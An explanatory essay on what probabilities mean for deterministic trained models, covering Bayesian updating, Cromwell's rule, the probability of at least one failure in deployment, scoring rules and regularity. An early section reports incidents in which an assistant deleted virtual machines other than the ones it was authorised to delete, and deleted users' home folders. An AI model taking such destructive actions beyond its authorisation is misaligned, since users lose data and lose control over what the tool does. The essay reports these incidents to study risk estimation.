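# Assigning probabilities of 0 and 1 to the behaviour of deterministic learned systems

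## What does it mean to give a probability to what a trained model will do?

A trained model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training and stops changing before release. After that, the model is a fixed function, so it either takes a given action on a given input or does not. Developers still speak of a 1% risk that a model will do something harmful. This can look like a mistake, because the probability of a harmful action on a given input would seem to be 1 if the model takes it and 0 if it does not.

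The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the opposite advice. His Cromwell's rule recommends keeping probability 1 for logical truths and 0 for logical falsehoods, and what a program will do to someone's files does not seem to be a matter of logic. Whether the two positions conflict depends on what a speaker means by "probability" and by "will take the action".

### The file-deletion example

Suppose a developer builds an assistant that can read, write and delete files on a user's computer. Before release, the developer tests it on 10,000 tasks, and it never deletes a file without being asked. After release, people will use it for one billion tasks. What is the probability that it will delete a file without being asked?

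The example is invented, but similar behaviour has been reported. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied a family of models in July 2026, describes a case from internal use at the company. A user had authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The model could not find them, picked three others without asking, and may have destroyed uncommitted work on one of them. OpenAI described the absolute rate of such behaviour as low. Six days after the card appeared, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) collected complaints from three developers who had lost files or live data. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, then quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who said there had been "a handful of reports". Most often, according to Sottiaux, the model had unrestricted access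 to the machine, tried to set up a temporary folder, and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. These reports establish that models sometimes delete things without being asked, but we cannot calculate how often from them because nobody published the number of tasks in which nothing went wrong.

### Weights, inputs and determinism

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses its weights to compute a score for every token that could come next. Software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An assistant acts through tools by writing commands in an agreed format. The software carries out each command and adds the result to the model's input. The file assistant's input therefore includes the user's request, the contents of the files it opens and the results of its earlier commands.

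A model is deterministic if it always gives the same output when its weights, input and settings are fixed. This is the case when the software always picks the token with the highest score, a setting known as greedy sampling or temperature 0. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies models in this form, as functions from inputs to outputs.

The software can also draw the next token at random, favouring high-scoring tokens, so that one input can lead to many outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests under greedy sampling, but when the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful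 answer. Computers usually generate random draws from a formula with a starting number, the seed, so in principle the model is deterministic again if the seed is counted as one of its settings.

### Credence, chance and frequency

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a statement, written as a number from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes the traditional way to measure it, by betting prices. Someone whose credence is 0.01 that the assistant will delete a file on the next task considers one cent a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if it does. Two people can hold different credences about the same model because they have different evidence. If an engineer has already run the input and knows whether the assistant deletes the file, a colleague who hasn't run it can still reasonably hold a credence of 0.01.

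A *chance* is a probability that belongs to a physical process itself and does not depend on what anyone believes. For example, a radium atom has a chance of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year. The puzzle about fixed weights is an argument about chance, since a deterministic process seems to leave no chances between 0 and 1.

A *frequency* is the share of cases in a population in which something happens. Philosophers often treat it as one account of physical probability, but it needs separate treatment for trained models, because a deterministic model can produce an output with a frequency strictly between 0 and 1 when its inputs vary. Wu and Hilton ran small deterministic models on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) randomly generated inputs and counted how often each token ranked first. They then worked with tokens whose frequencies were between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

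A frequency of this kind depends on both the model and the population of inputs. For example, an assistant that deletes files only when a folder name contains an unusual character will do so more often in an office where such names are common, even though its weights are the same. A system's *operational distribution* is the set of inputs it meets in real use, together with their frequencies. The *failure rate*, p, is the probability that one use drawn from a stated distribution leads to the action in question.

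### The axioms and Bayes' theorem

All three kinds of probability are normally held to the same rules, which the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov set out in 1933. For events A and B, and with Ω for the set of all possible outcomes, the basic ones are:

1. P(A) ≥ 0. No probability is negative.
2. P(Ω) = 1. It is certain that one of the possible outcomes occurs.
3. P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B), if A and B cannot both happen.

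It follows that P(not A) = 1 − P(A). Frequencies obey these rules because they are proportions. The argument for credences, known as the Dutch book argument, is based on betting. Suppose someone has credence 0.01 that the assistant will delete a file and 0.95 that it will not, and sells a one-dollar bet on each, for 1 cent and 95 cents. The seller takes in 96 cents and has to pay out a dollar whatever the assistant does.

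The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that assigning 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one satisfies all the probability axioms. It rejects this as an adequate interpretation of probability, because probability must at least be able to take values in between. Insisting on 0 or 1 for a model's behaviour is therefore consistent with the axioms, but it gives no guidance to anyone who does not yet know which sentences about that behaviour are true.

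The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the share of B's probability that A takes up as well:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) > 0.

For a fair die, the probability of a 1 given that the result is odd is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. Now let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence. By the definition, P(H and E) equals both P(H | E) × P(E) and P(E | H) × P(H). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(E) gives Bayes' theorem:

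P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis H before taking the evidence E into account, and P(H | E) is the *posterior*, its probability afterwards. Bayesians hold that a person who becomes certain of E, and nothing else, should change their probability for H from the prior to the posterior.

In the file-deletion example, suppose for simplicity that the developer considers only two failure rates possible, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and gives each a credence of 0.5. If the test tasks are independent draws, 10,000 of them without a deletion have probability (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 0.37 under the higher rate and about 0.99 under the lower. The posterior for the higher rate is

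(0.37 × 0.5) / (0.37 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 0.27.

A developer who started with a credence of 0.9 in the higher rate would end at 0.77 after the same tests. Over one billion tasks drawn the same way, the higher rate implies an average of 100,000 deletions and the lower rate 1,000. The tests shift the developer's credence between the two rates, but some users will almost certainly lose files under either one.

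### Prior and posterior on a developer's timeline

A probability is "prior" or "posterior" relative to a particular piece of evidence, so the same number can be both. Before training, the weights do not exist, and a developer's credence that the model will delete something without being asked can be based only on earlier models and plans for the new one. That credence is the prior for the tests. The developer updates it on the test results to get a posterior, which at release becomes the prior for evidence from real use. After training ends, the weights stay the same while the developer's evidence changes.

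Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI took past conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and used an automatic grader to label the results. It estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies in real use would violate its harassment policy. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's paper on the method, treats the simulated rate as a prediction that the developer can check after release by measuring real use in the same way. When the company simulated GPT-5.5, whose real rates it could observe, the estimates for disallowed content were off by a median factor of 1.2. The estimate of 8.6 per 100,000 is a frequency, and the median error is part of the evidence for how much credence to give it.

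### Four things "the model will do A" can mean

Even with the kind of probability settled, the sentence "the model will delete a file unasked" is ambiguous. It can mean that the model will do so:

- On this input. The request, the files and the settings are all given. For a deterministic model the statement is already true or false, and 1% can only express someone's credence.
- On a random use. Someone draws one task from the operational distribution, and the probability is the failure rate p. A rate of 1% would mean about ten million deletions in a billion tasks.
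- At least once in deployment. The statement is true if any of the billion tasks leads to a deletion. Its probability depends on the number of tasks as well as on p.
- On some possible input. The statement is true if there is any input at all, however strange, on which the model deletes a file, even if no user ever types it. This is again a fixed fact about a deterministic model, and 1% would be a credence that such an input exists.

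The probability that a model fails on a particular input can be very different from its failure rate across the inputs users send. An assistant may be certain to delete a file on one unusual input and still have a failure rate so low that no user ever sees it happen.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic draw similar distinctions in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They start from the probability that one query, run with random sampling, produces the behaviour. From it they define the share of queries for which that probability exceeds a threshold, the highest such probability among n sampled queries (the "worst-query risk"), and the probability that n queries with one answer each produce the behaviour at least once. Worst-query risk is narrower than the question of whether any possible input produces the behaviour, because it covers only the sampled queries, and an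 attacker can search outside that sample.

### The probability of at least one occurrence

The probability of at least one occurrence follows from the failure rate in three steps. One use passes without the action with probability 1 − p. If the m uses are independent draws from the same distribution, all of them pass without it with probability (1 − p)^m. "At least once" is the opposite of "never", so

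P(at least one occurrence in m uses) = 1 − (1 − p)^m.

Jones and colleagues use a more general formula, 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_m), in which each query i has its own probability p_i. If the model is deterministic and the inputs are known, every p_i is 0 or 1, and so is the result. Before release, the developer doesn't know which inputs will arrive. Averaging over the possible inputs replaces each p_i with p and gives the formula above.

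The probability of at least one occurrence differs from the expected number of occurrences, which is m × p. With p = 10^-6 and m = 10^6, the expected number is 1, but the probability of at least one occurrence is 1 − (1 − 10^-6)^1,000,000, or about 0.63. The average is 1 because there is a 37% probability of no occurrence, a 37% probability of exactly one, and a 26% probability of two or more. Angell and colleagues conflate the two quantities in a footnote on this case. They correctly give the average as one harmful output a day for a million daily queries, but then write 1 − (1 − ε)^n ≈ nε = 1, where ε is the probability of harm per query. That approximation is good only when nε is much smaller than 1.

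For the one billion tasks of the file-deletion example, the two quantities compare as follows.

| Failure rate p | Expected deletions | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 1, to more than 400 decimal places |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 0.63 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.01 | 0.00995 |

A 1% risk of at least one deletion in deployment therefore requires a failure rate of about 1 in 100 billion. That is about a billion times lower than the failure rate for a 1% risk on a random use, which is 1 in 100.

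The formula assumes that p is known, which it rarely is. A developer who is unsure of p has to average the formula's results for the possible values of p, weighting each by their credence in that value. Someone who gives credence 0.5 to a rate of 1 in 1 billion and 0.5 to a rate of 1 in 100 billion should put the probability of at least one deletion at about 0.32.

Real use can also violate the assumption of independence. Suppose that a million tasks consist of 100,000 different inputs, each of which ten users submit in identical form. A deterministic model deletes a file either for all ten users or for none. With p = 10^-6, the expected number of deletions is still 1, but the probability of at least one falls from 0.63 to about 0.095, because deletions come in batches of ten. The product m × p remains an upper limit on this probability even when the uses are dependent, so a developer who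 reports it instead of the exact figure can only err by overstating the risk of at least one deletion.

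## Does Bayesian reasoning allow a probability of exactly 0 or 1?

Bayesian reasoning allows both values, since the axioms of probability permit them and require 1 for logical truths and 0 for logical falsehoods. Bayesians who warn against 0 and 1 object only to starting with either value on a matter of fact, because a person who does so can never learn otherwise.

### Why a prior of 0 or 1 never moves

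Put a prior of 0 into Bayes' theorem and the result is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × 0 / P(E) = 0.

With a prior of 1, "not H" has probability 0, so all of E's probability comes from cases where H is true. P(E) therefore equals P(E | H), the two cancel in Bayes' theorem, and the posterior is 1. Both results hold for any evidence E with probability above 0.

In the file-deletion example, let H be the statement that the assistant will delete at least one file unasked during deployment. Shortly before release, an outside tester reports that the assistant wiped a folder nobody had mentioned. Testers make mistakes, so the report is not conclusive. Suppose that the probability of getting such a report is 0.5 if H is true and 0.0005 if H is false, which makes the report 1,000 times likelier under H. A developer whose prior for H was 0.001 now has a posterior of

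(0.5 × 0.001) / (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.0005 × 0.999) ≈ 0.50.

A second, independent report of the same strength raises the developer's probability to 0.999. For a colleague whose prior was 0, the numerator in Bayes' theorem is 0 at every update. After a hundred reports the colleague's probability is still 0, and the colleague has to conclude that all hundred testers were wrong.

With a credence of 0 in H, the colleague ignores every report, but direct evidence causes a different problem. Suppose the colleague watches the released assistant delete a user's file. The colleague's credence in seeing this was also 0, so the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* defines updating only for evidence whose credence was not 0 beforehand, so the colleague has no rule for what to believe next.

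### Cromwell's rule

In *The Philosophy of Statistics*, Lindley (2000) writes every probability as p(A | B), your probability for A when you know or assume B. His first axiom keeps probabilities between 0 and 1 and sets p(A | A) = 1. Cromwell's rule strengthens that axiom by allowing p(A | B) = 1 only if A is a logical consequence of B, so p(A | B) can be 0 only if B logically rules A out. The name refers to a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell asked the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

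Lindley explained the reason for the rule in his book *Making Decisions*, in a passage that Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* reproduces. He thought it absurd to hold a belief that no data could change. He advised leaving a small probability, perhaps one in a million, that the moon is made of green cheese, because someone who gave the idea zero probability would not change their mind even if astronauts returned with samples of the cheese.

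The exception for logic covers statements such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "the assistant will delete a file or it will not". A deterministic model is an awkward case, because its output follows logically from its weights and input even when nobody has worked it out.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bayesians disagree about whether rationality requires a person's credence in a contingent statement, one that could be true or false, to lie strictly between 0 and 1. An older edition of its *Bayesian Epistemology* entry reports that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey excluded these extreme values, while the mathematician Bruno de Finetti required only that credences obey the probability axioms. By de Finetti's standard, a developer with a credence of 0 in a deletion makes no logical error. Lindley's reason still applies to that developer, because it concerns what will happen when evidence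 arrives.

### Odds and log odds

The effect of evidence is easier to see in odds. The odds of a statement are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, P / (1 − P), so a probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. Writing Bayes' theorem once for H and once for "not H" and dividing the first by the second removes P(E) and leaves

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

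The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. In the example it is 1,000, which turns prior odds of 1 to 999 into 1,000 to 999, or nearly even. Prior odds of 0 to 1 stay at 0 to 1 when multiplied by any finite number.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The physicist E. T. Jaynes recommended this form and measured evidence in decibels, defined as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. The developer starts at about −30 decibels and the tester's report adds 30, which gives about 0, or a probability of about one half.

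| Probability | Odds | Log odds (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | minus infinity |
| 0.000001 | 1 to 999,999 | −60 |
| 0.001 | 1 to 999 | −30 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 999 to 1 | 30 |
| 1 | infinite | plus infinity |

### Yudkowsky's argument that 0 and 1 are not probabilities

In 2008 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky went further than Lindley in his essay *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*. He begins by noting that mathematicians do not count infinity as an integer, because counting up never reaches it and it does not obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. He then argues that odds and log odds are as legitimate a way to express uncertainty as probabilities, since each can be converted into the others without loss.

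The log-odds scale suits Yudkowsky's argument because the distance between two points equals the amount of evidence needed to go from one to the other. On the ordinary scale, 0.9999 and 0.99999 are closer together than 0.502 and 0.503. In log odds, the first pair is 10 decibels apart and the second about 0.02. Getting from any other probability to 0 or 1 takes an infinite amount of evidence. Yudkowsky adds that many theorems need special clauses for 0 and 1, as Bayes' theorem does for evidence of probability 0. He proposes to leave both numbers out of the probabilities, as mathematicians leave plus and minus infinity out of the real numbers.

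One reply is that probability theory needs probabilities of 0 and 1. The axioms assign 1 to the statement that the assistant will either delete a file or not, and 0 to the statement that it will do both. Without a total of 1, we cannot calculate P(not A) as 1 − P(A), or split a probability into cases and add them up again. (When there are infinitely many possible outcomes, the standard theory even assigns 0 to some events that can happen.) Yudkowsky concedes that theorists would have to derive such results again. He also answers that a die is not certain to show a number from 1 to 6, because it might land on its edge. But that is a reason to add "anything else" to the list of outcomes, and the completed list still has probability 1. Yudkowsky calls this kind of entry a "magical symbol" and says he would prefer a theory without one, but he does not provide it.

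The infinities also depend on the notation. On the scale −log P, which information theorists use to measure how surprising an event is, a probability of 1 becomes 0, and only a probability of 0 becomes infinite. By the same argument, 1 would now be a probability and 0 would not, although saying that A has probability 1 is the same as saying that "not A" has probability 0. Yudkowsky chooses log odds because they measure evidence. However, no finite amount of evidence leads from 0.5 to 1 in any notation. This restricts how a person can reasonably come to hold a credence of 1, but it doesn't settle whether 1 is a probability.

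The advice against assigning probabilities of 0 or 1 still applies to empirical claims. *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, presents it in this form. A person who was not infinitely certain before making any observations will not become so after a finite number of them, provided that each has a finite likelihood ratio. The article mentions that some people would extend the rule to logical facts.

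The condition that likelihood ratios be finite excludes a common case. If the hypothesis is that the assistant never deletes a file without being asked, such a deletion has probability 0 under it. If a developer is certain they saw one, the evidence against the hypothesis is infinitely strong, and they have to lower its probability to exactly 0.

### Certainty about the evidence

The usual Bayesian rule for learning, *conditionalization*, assigns probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a person who learns E lowers their credence in every possibility incompatible with E to 0 and multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they add up to 1.

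Consider again the developer who gave a credence of 0.5 each to failure rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 and then ran 10,000 tests. Before the tests there were four possibilities:

| | No deletion in the tests | At least one deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of 1 in 10,000 | 0.184 | 0.316 |
| Rate of 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.495 | 0.005 |

When the tests show no deletion, the developer sets the right-hand column to 0 and divides the left-hand column by its total, 0.679. The credence in the higher rate ends at 0.27, as before. The credence that the tests contained no deletion rises from 0.679 to exactly 1, and conditionalization can never lower it again, even though the claim is empirical.

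In Lindley's notation, giving E a probability of 1 after conditioning on it does not break Cromwell's rule, because E is a logical consequence of itself and p(E | E) is 1 by the first axiom. But the notation cannot represent doubt about whether E is true. The older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as a problem for conditionalization, since scientists sometimes give up evidence they had accepted.

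Jeffrey's solution was to let an observation change the credence in E without taking it all the way to 1. If P_old and P_new stand for the credences before and after the observation, Jeffrey's rule is

P_new(H) = P_old(H | E) × P_new(E) + P_old(H | not E) × P_new(not E).

Suppose the developer knows about the tests only from a log file. The log shows no deletions, but the logging software has a fault and may have lost some entries. After reading the log, the developer has a credence of 0.9 that the tests really contained no deletion. If they did not, the credence in the higher rate should be 0.27. If they did, it should be 0.316 / (0.316 + 0.005), or about 0.98. Jeffrey's rule weights the two:

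0.27 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 ≈ 0.34.

Doubt about the log partly reverses the update from the clean result, but it also lets the developer revise that update later. If a backup copy appears to show a deletion missing from the log, and the developer's credence in a clean run falls to 0.05, the same formula gives a probability of about 0.95 for the higher rate. A developer who had conditionalized on "the tests contained no deletion" could not make that correction.

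Jeffrey's rule is more general than ordinary conditionalization, which is the special case where C = P_new(E) = 1. Its weakness is that it takes the new probability of E, 0.9 in this example, as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a person would have to specify the complete direct effect of an observation on their credences, and doubts that anyone has ever done so.

A developer can also avoid the rule by taking as evidence only that the log shows no deletions. Suppose the log always looks clean after a clean run, and that the faulty software has a 0.235 probability of hiding any deletions, whichever failure rate is true. Ordinary conditionalization on what the log shows then gives the same 0.34. The developer is still certain, but only of the contents of a file that anyone can reread. This method is usually easier for test results, because engineers can measure how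 often logging software loses entries.

### The penalty for a forecast of 0

A credence of 0 can also hurt a forecaster who never updates. A *scoring rule* assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known, and it is *proper* if forecasters expect their best average score when they report their actual credence. Proper rules can differ greatly in how they score credences of 0 and 1.

The Brier score for a single event is (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better. Lindley describes the same formula as a penalty that de Finetti used, and mentions that such scores have been used to train weather forecasters. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) traces it to a proposal by Good in 1952. If the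 assistant deletes a file, the penalties are as follows.

| Forecast of a deletion | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999998 | 13.8 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite |

Under the Brier score, a developer who said 0 does barely worse than one who said 0.001. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, regards this as a defect. When an event has a true probability of 1/10, a constant forecast of 0 gets a better average Brier score than a constant forecast of 1/4, by 1/80. Likewise, a forecast of 0 beats a forecast of 1/400 when the true probability is 1/1,000. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) points out that, in general, if the true probability is below one half, a forecast of 0 beats every forecast that is more than twice the true probability.

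The difference comes from how sensitive each score is to small errors. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) measures this by the second derivative of the best attainable average score, which is 2 for the Brier score at every true probability p and 1 / (p(1 − p)) for the logarithmic score. The latter is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 1,000 at p = 0.001, and grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) therefore recommends the logarithmic score where it matters whether a probability is very low or extremely low, as it does for a developer with a billion tasks ahead.

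Jewson recommends scoring forecasts by the likelihood, whose logarithm is the logarithmic score with the sign reversed. A forecast of 0 or 1 receives the worst possible likelihood only once it has failed, not in every case as Jewson claims. If an event has a true probability of 1/1,000, there is a 90% probability that it never happens in 100 trials, and the forecast of 0 then gets a perfect score and beats a forecast of 1/400. A developer who says "never" will likewise have the best score until the first deletion.

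Infinite penalties are awkward in software, so programmers often cap them. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which scores the confidence of AI agents, restricts every forecast to the range from 10^-6 to 1 − 10^-6 before computing the logarithmic score. A forecast of 0 is then scored as one in a million, and its penalty is at most 13.8.

*AlphaBet* (2026), on training language models to forecast events, considers a version of such a limit that changes only the probability given to the actual outcome, raising it to 0.001 if it was lower. With this change, the score is no longer proper. Suppose a forecaster's real credence in a deletion is 0.0005. If the deletion happens, reporting 0.0005 and reporting 0 score the same, because both are raised to 0.001. If it does not happen, reporting 0 scores slightly better. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting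 0, and the formula shows that this is true for any credence below about 0.0027. A model trained on this score would have an incentive to report 0 for the rare events for which developers want small, accurate probabilities.

### What a developer claims by saying "never"

A developer who says "The assistant will never delete a file without being asked" may be promising to repair the damage if it does, or may loosely mean "very rarely". If the developer means a credence of exactly 0 in such a deletion, that credence cannot have come from the tests. The clean result is hardly evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 1,000,000, and no larger number of clean tests would reduce the credence in that rate to 0. Unless the developer has a proof, they had already assigned the 0 before testing began.

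A bet can test whether a developer's credence in a deletion is 0. If it is, the fair price of a bet on a deletion is nothing, however large the payout, so the developer should be willing to promise a billion dollars to the first user who loses a file and charge nothing for the promise. People also refuse bets for other reasons, such as disliking them, but a company that would want a fee for this guarantee does not have a credence of 0.

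Rounding a small probability down to 0 can be harmless for one task but badly wrong for a whole deployment. A developer who thinks the failure rate is one in a million may reasonably ignore the risk on the next task. Over a billion tasks, however, that rate produces an average of 1,000 failures, so the developer has to multiply before rounding.

The developer still has to choose a prior that satisfies Cromwell's rule. One in a thousand and one in a million both do, but they lead to different decisions. After the outside tester's report, a developer who started at one in a thousand has a probability of 0.50 and would probably delay the release. A developer who started at one in a million has a probability of 0.001 and needs a second report of the same strength to reach 0.50.

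## Is an event with probability zero impossible?

In standard probability theory, an impossible event always has probability 0, but an event with probability 0 can still happen. Some philosophers think rational credences should satisfy a stricter requirement, *regularity*, under which only impossible events have probability 0, and therefore only events that are bound to happen have probability 1. Cromwell's rule is one form of regularity.

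### Kinds of possibility

Tang's *Regularity Reformulated* distinguishes versions of regularity by what they mean by "possible". The philosophers Abner Shimony, John Kemeny and Rudolf Carnap meant logical possibility, so their version permits credence 1 only in logical truths. David Lewis seems to have meant metaphysical possibility, which covers every way the world could have been. If water could not have been anything but H2O, as many philosophers hold, Lewis's version permits credence 1 that water is H2O, even though chemists had to discover it. Robert Stalnaker means whatever a person's knowledge does not rule out. Alan Hájek, who states a version of regularity without accepting it, uses *doxastic* possibility, meaning what a person's beliefs leave open.

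Tang finds problems with all of them. The logical and metaphysical versions forbid people to be certain that they exist. The versions based on knowledge and belief can be too permissive. Someone who believes that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE could give that belief a credence of 1, although the evidence is far from conclusive.

*Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran, 2014) also defines regularity by what a person leaves open, but in terms of certainty instead of belief. In this version, a person should have credence 0 in a statement only if they are certain that it is false. This is weaker than Cromwell's rule because it doesn't limit what people may be certain of. It allows a developer who is dogmatically certain that the assistant will never delete a file unasked to give such a deletion credence 0, but not a developer who admits that it could happen. For a deterministic model,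 this version also differs from the logical one, because a developer who has not run the model on an input leaves open outputs that the weights and the input already rule out.

### The betting argument

Suppose a developer has credence 1 that the assistant will not delete any files unasked during deployment. By the betting interpretation of credence, one dollar is then a fair price for a bet that pays one dollar if no such deletion occurs. A developer who buys the bet can lose a dollar but cannot make a profit, because the payout only returns the price. Shimony argued in 1955 that a rational person would avoid such a position. Tang calls it a *weak Dutch book*, a system of bets that brings a net loss in at least one possible outcome and a net gain in none.

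An ordinary Dutch book guarantees a loss. In the earlier example, the two bets brought in 96 cents and cost the seller a dollar in either case. The developer with credence 1 loses only if there is a deletion, and gives that outcome credence 0. De Canson (2020) points out in *Beliefs About the Unobserved* that it is hard to say what is wrong with the developer's bet without assuming the conclusion. The bet is harmless from the developer's point of view, and replying that the developer should not be so certain just asserts regularity. De Canson quotes Hájek's example of an omniscient God, who would accept such bets and be "none the worse for that".

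Easwaran agrees with Shimony that nobody should accept a possible loss with no possible gain, but denies that a credence of 0 or 1 commits anyone to do so. Shimony's argument assumes that people must accept bets at exactly the fair price. If they only have to accept bets at better prices, the ordinary Dutch book still works, because the seller can charge one cent more for each bet, take in 98 cents and still lose two. The weak Dutch book no longer does. A developer with credence 0 in a deletion who sells a one-dollar bet on it for one cent gains a cent if there is no deletion, so a gain is now possible. If the price is zero, the expected gain is also zero, and the developer can use the possibility of a loss as a tiebreaker and refuse. On this view, a company with credence 0 in a deletion could decline to give away the billion-dollar guarantee described earlier, but should be willing to sell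 it for a cent.

### Possible events with probability 0

The standard counterexample to regularity is an ideal dart with a perfectly sharp tip. The dart is sure to hit the board, and its probability of landing in any region is proportional to the region's area. A circle around the centre with a tenth of the board's radius covers 1/100 of the area, and one with a thousandth of the radius covers a millionth. The exact centre lies inside every such circle, however small, so the probability of hitting it is smaller than every positive real number and must be 0. The same reasoning gives every other point probability 0, yet the dart lands on some point. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* concludes that in the standard theory, events with probability 0 "occur all the time".

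Nearly every point on the board must have probability 0, even if some points are more likely than others. At most ten points can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on. Going through these groups in turn produces a list of every point with a positive probability. But no list, even an infinite one, can contain all the points on the board, so the rest have probability 0. The axioms allow this because they let us add up probabilities only over a list.

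Real darts do not have perfectly sharp tips, so Easwaran also gives the more realistic example of the exact value of a physical constant, such as the exponent in a law of gravitation. Measurements leave a range of values open. For any number n, a physicist can divide the range into n intervals that seem about equally likely, so an exact value inside one of them has a probability of at most about 1/n. The physicist might reserve some credence for a special value, such as an exponent of exactly 2, but cannot do this for every value in the range.

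In mathematical terms, an event is a set of outcomes. The event is impossible if the set is empty, and its probability measures how large the set is. "The dart hits the centre" has probability 0 because its set has an area of 0, but it is possible because the set contains one outcome.

Lewis had another argument for regularity. Someone who learns a statement B to which they gave credence 0 has no way to update, like the colleague who saw a deletion after ruling it out. Easwaran replies that this is so only if we define conditional probability by division. Karl Popper treated it as basic and required only that

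P(A | B) × P(B) = P(A and B).

If P(B) is 0, both sides of P(A and B) = P(A | B)P(B) are 0 whatever the value of P(A | B), so we can settle that value on other grounds. For example, the probability that the dart lands on the vertical line through the centre is 0, but given that it does, the probability that it lands in the upper half is 1/2. The colleague could likewise have already had credences conditional on a deletion.

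### Infinitesimal probabilities

In 1980, Lewis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed to save regularity by allowing infinitesimal probabilities. An *infinitesimal* is greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. The mathematician Abraham Robinson had shown in the 1960s that there are number systems, the *hyperreals*, that contain both infinitesimals and the real numbers and obey the same rules of arithmetic. Bernstein and Wattenberg proved in 1969 that every point between 0 and 1 can have the same infinitesimal probability, while the probability of any interval differs from its length by at most an infinitesimal. However, defenders of the proposal have to give up the rule for adding probabilities over infinite lists and keep it only for finite ones.

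Infinitesimals do not solve the problem of priors that evidence cannot change. Easwaran shows that evidence with an ordinary positive probability cannot raise an infinitesimal credence to an ordinary one. The outside tester's report in the earlier example multiplied the odds of a deletion by 1,000, but 1,000 times an infinitesimal is still infinitesimal. A developer who started with an infinitesimal credence would still have one after a hundred such reports, and would be hardly better off than the colleague who started at 0.

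### Williamson's infinite run of heads

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that some possible events have probability exactly 0 even if infinitesimals are available. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once a second for ever, and let x be the probability that every toss lands heads. For this to happen, the first toss must land heads, which has probability 1/2, and so must all the later ones. The tosses are independent, so

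x = 1/2 × P(every toss from the second onwards lands heads).

But the tosses from the second onwards are also an endless series of tosses of a fair coin, and differ from the full series only in starting one second later. Williamson calls the two events isomorphic, meaning that they have the same structure, and concludes that they have the same probability. The equation becomes x = x/2, and its only solution is x = 0. Since hyperreals obey the same algebra, x cannot be an infinitesimal either.

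Howson (2019) replies in *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument* that the two events are not isomorphic. The first event happens only if every toss lands heads, while two sequences make the second happen, because the first toss can land either way. If each sequence has the same infinitesimal probability, the second event is twice as likely as the first, and the equation becomes x = 1/2 × 2x, which is true for every x. Howson adds that Bernstein and Wattenberg's result already implied that such an assignment is consistent.

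Parker (2018) argues in *Symmetry arguments against regular probability* that this reply misses the point, because Williamson was comparing physical events, not the sets that represent them. Williamson pairs each toss in the first event with the next toss in the second, and the result of the first toss is not part of the second event. Similarly, winning the lottery does not become a different event because we can divide it into winning with tuna for lunch and winning without. Parker supports the claim of equal probability with two premises: the laws of physics are the same at all times and places, and the chance of an event depends only on those laws and on local circumstances. If both are true, starting a run of heads a second earlier cannot make it less likely.

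Howson is right that infinitesimal probabilities do not contradict the axioms that remain. Williamson's argument needs the further premise that physically similar events have equal chances. Parker's defence shows that keeping infinitesimals by rejecting this premise means accepting that probabilities change when a series of tosses is shifted in time. Howson accepts this, since the change is only infinitesimal and he considers that an acceptable margin of error for physics.

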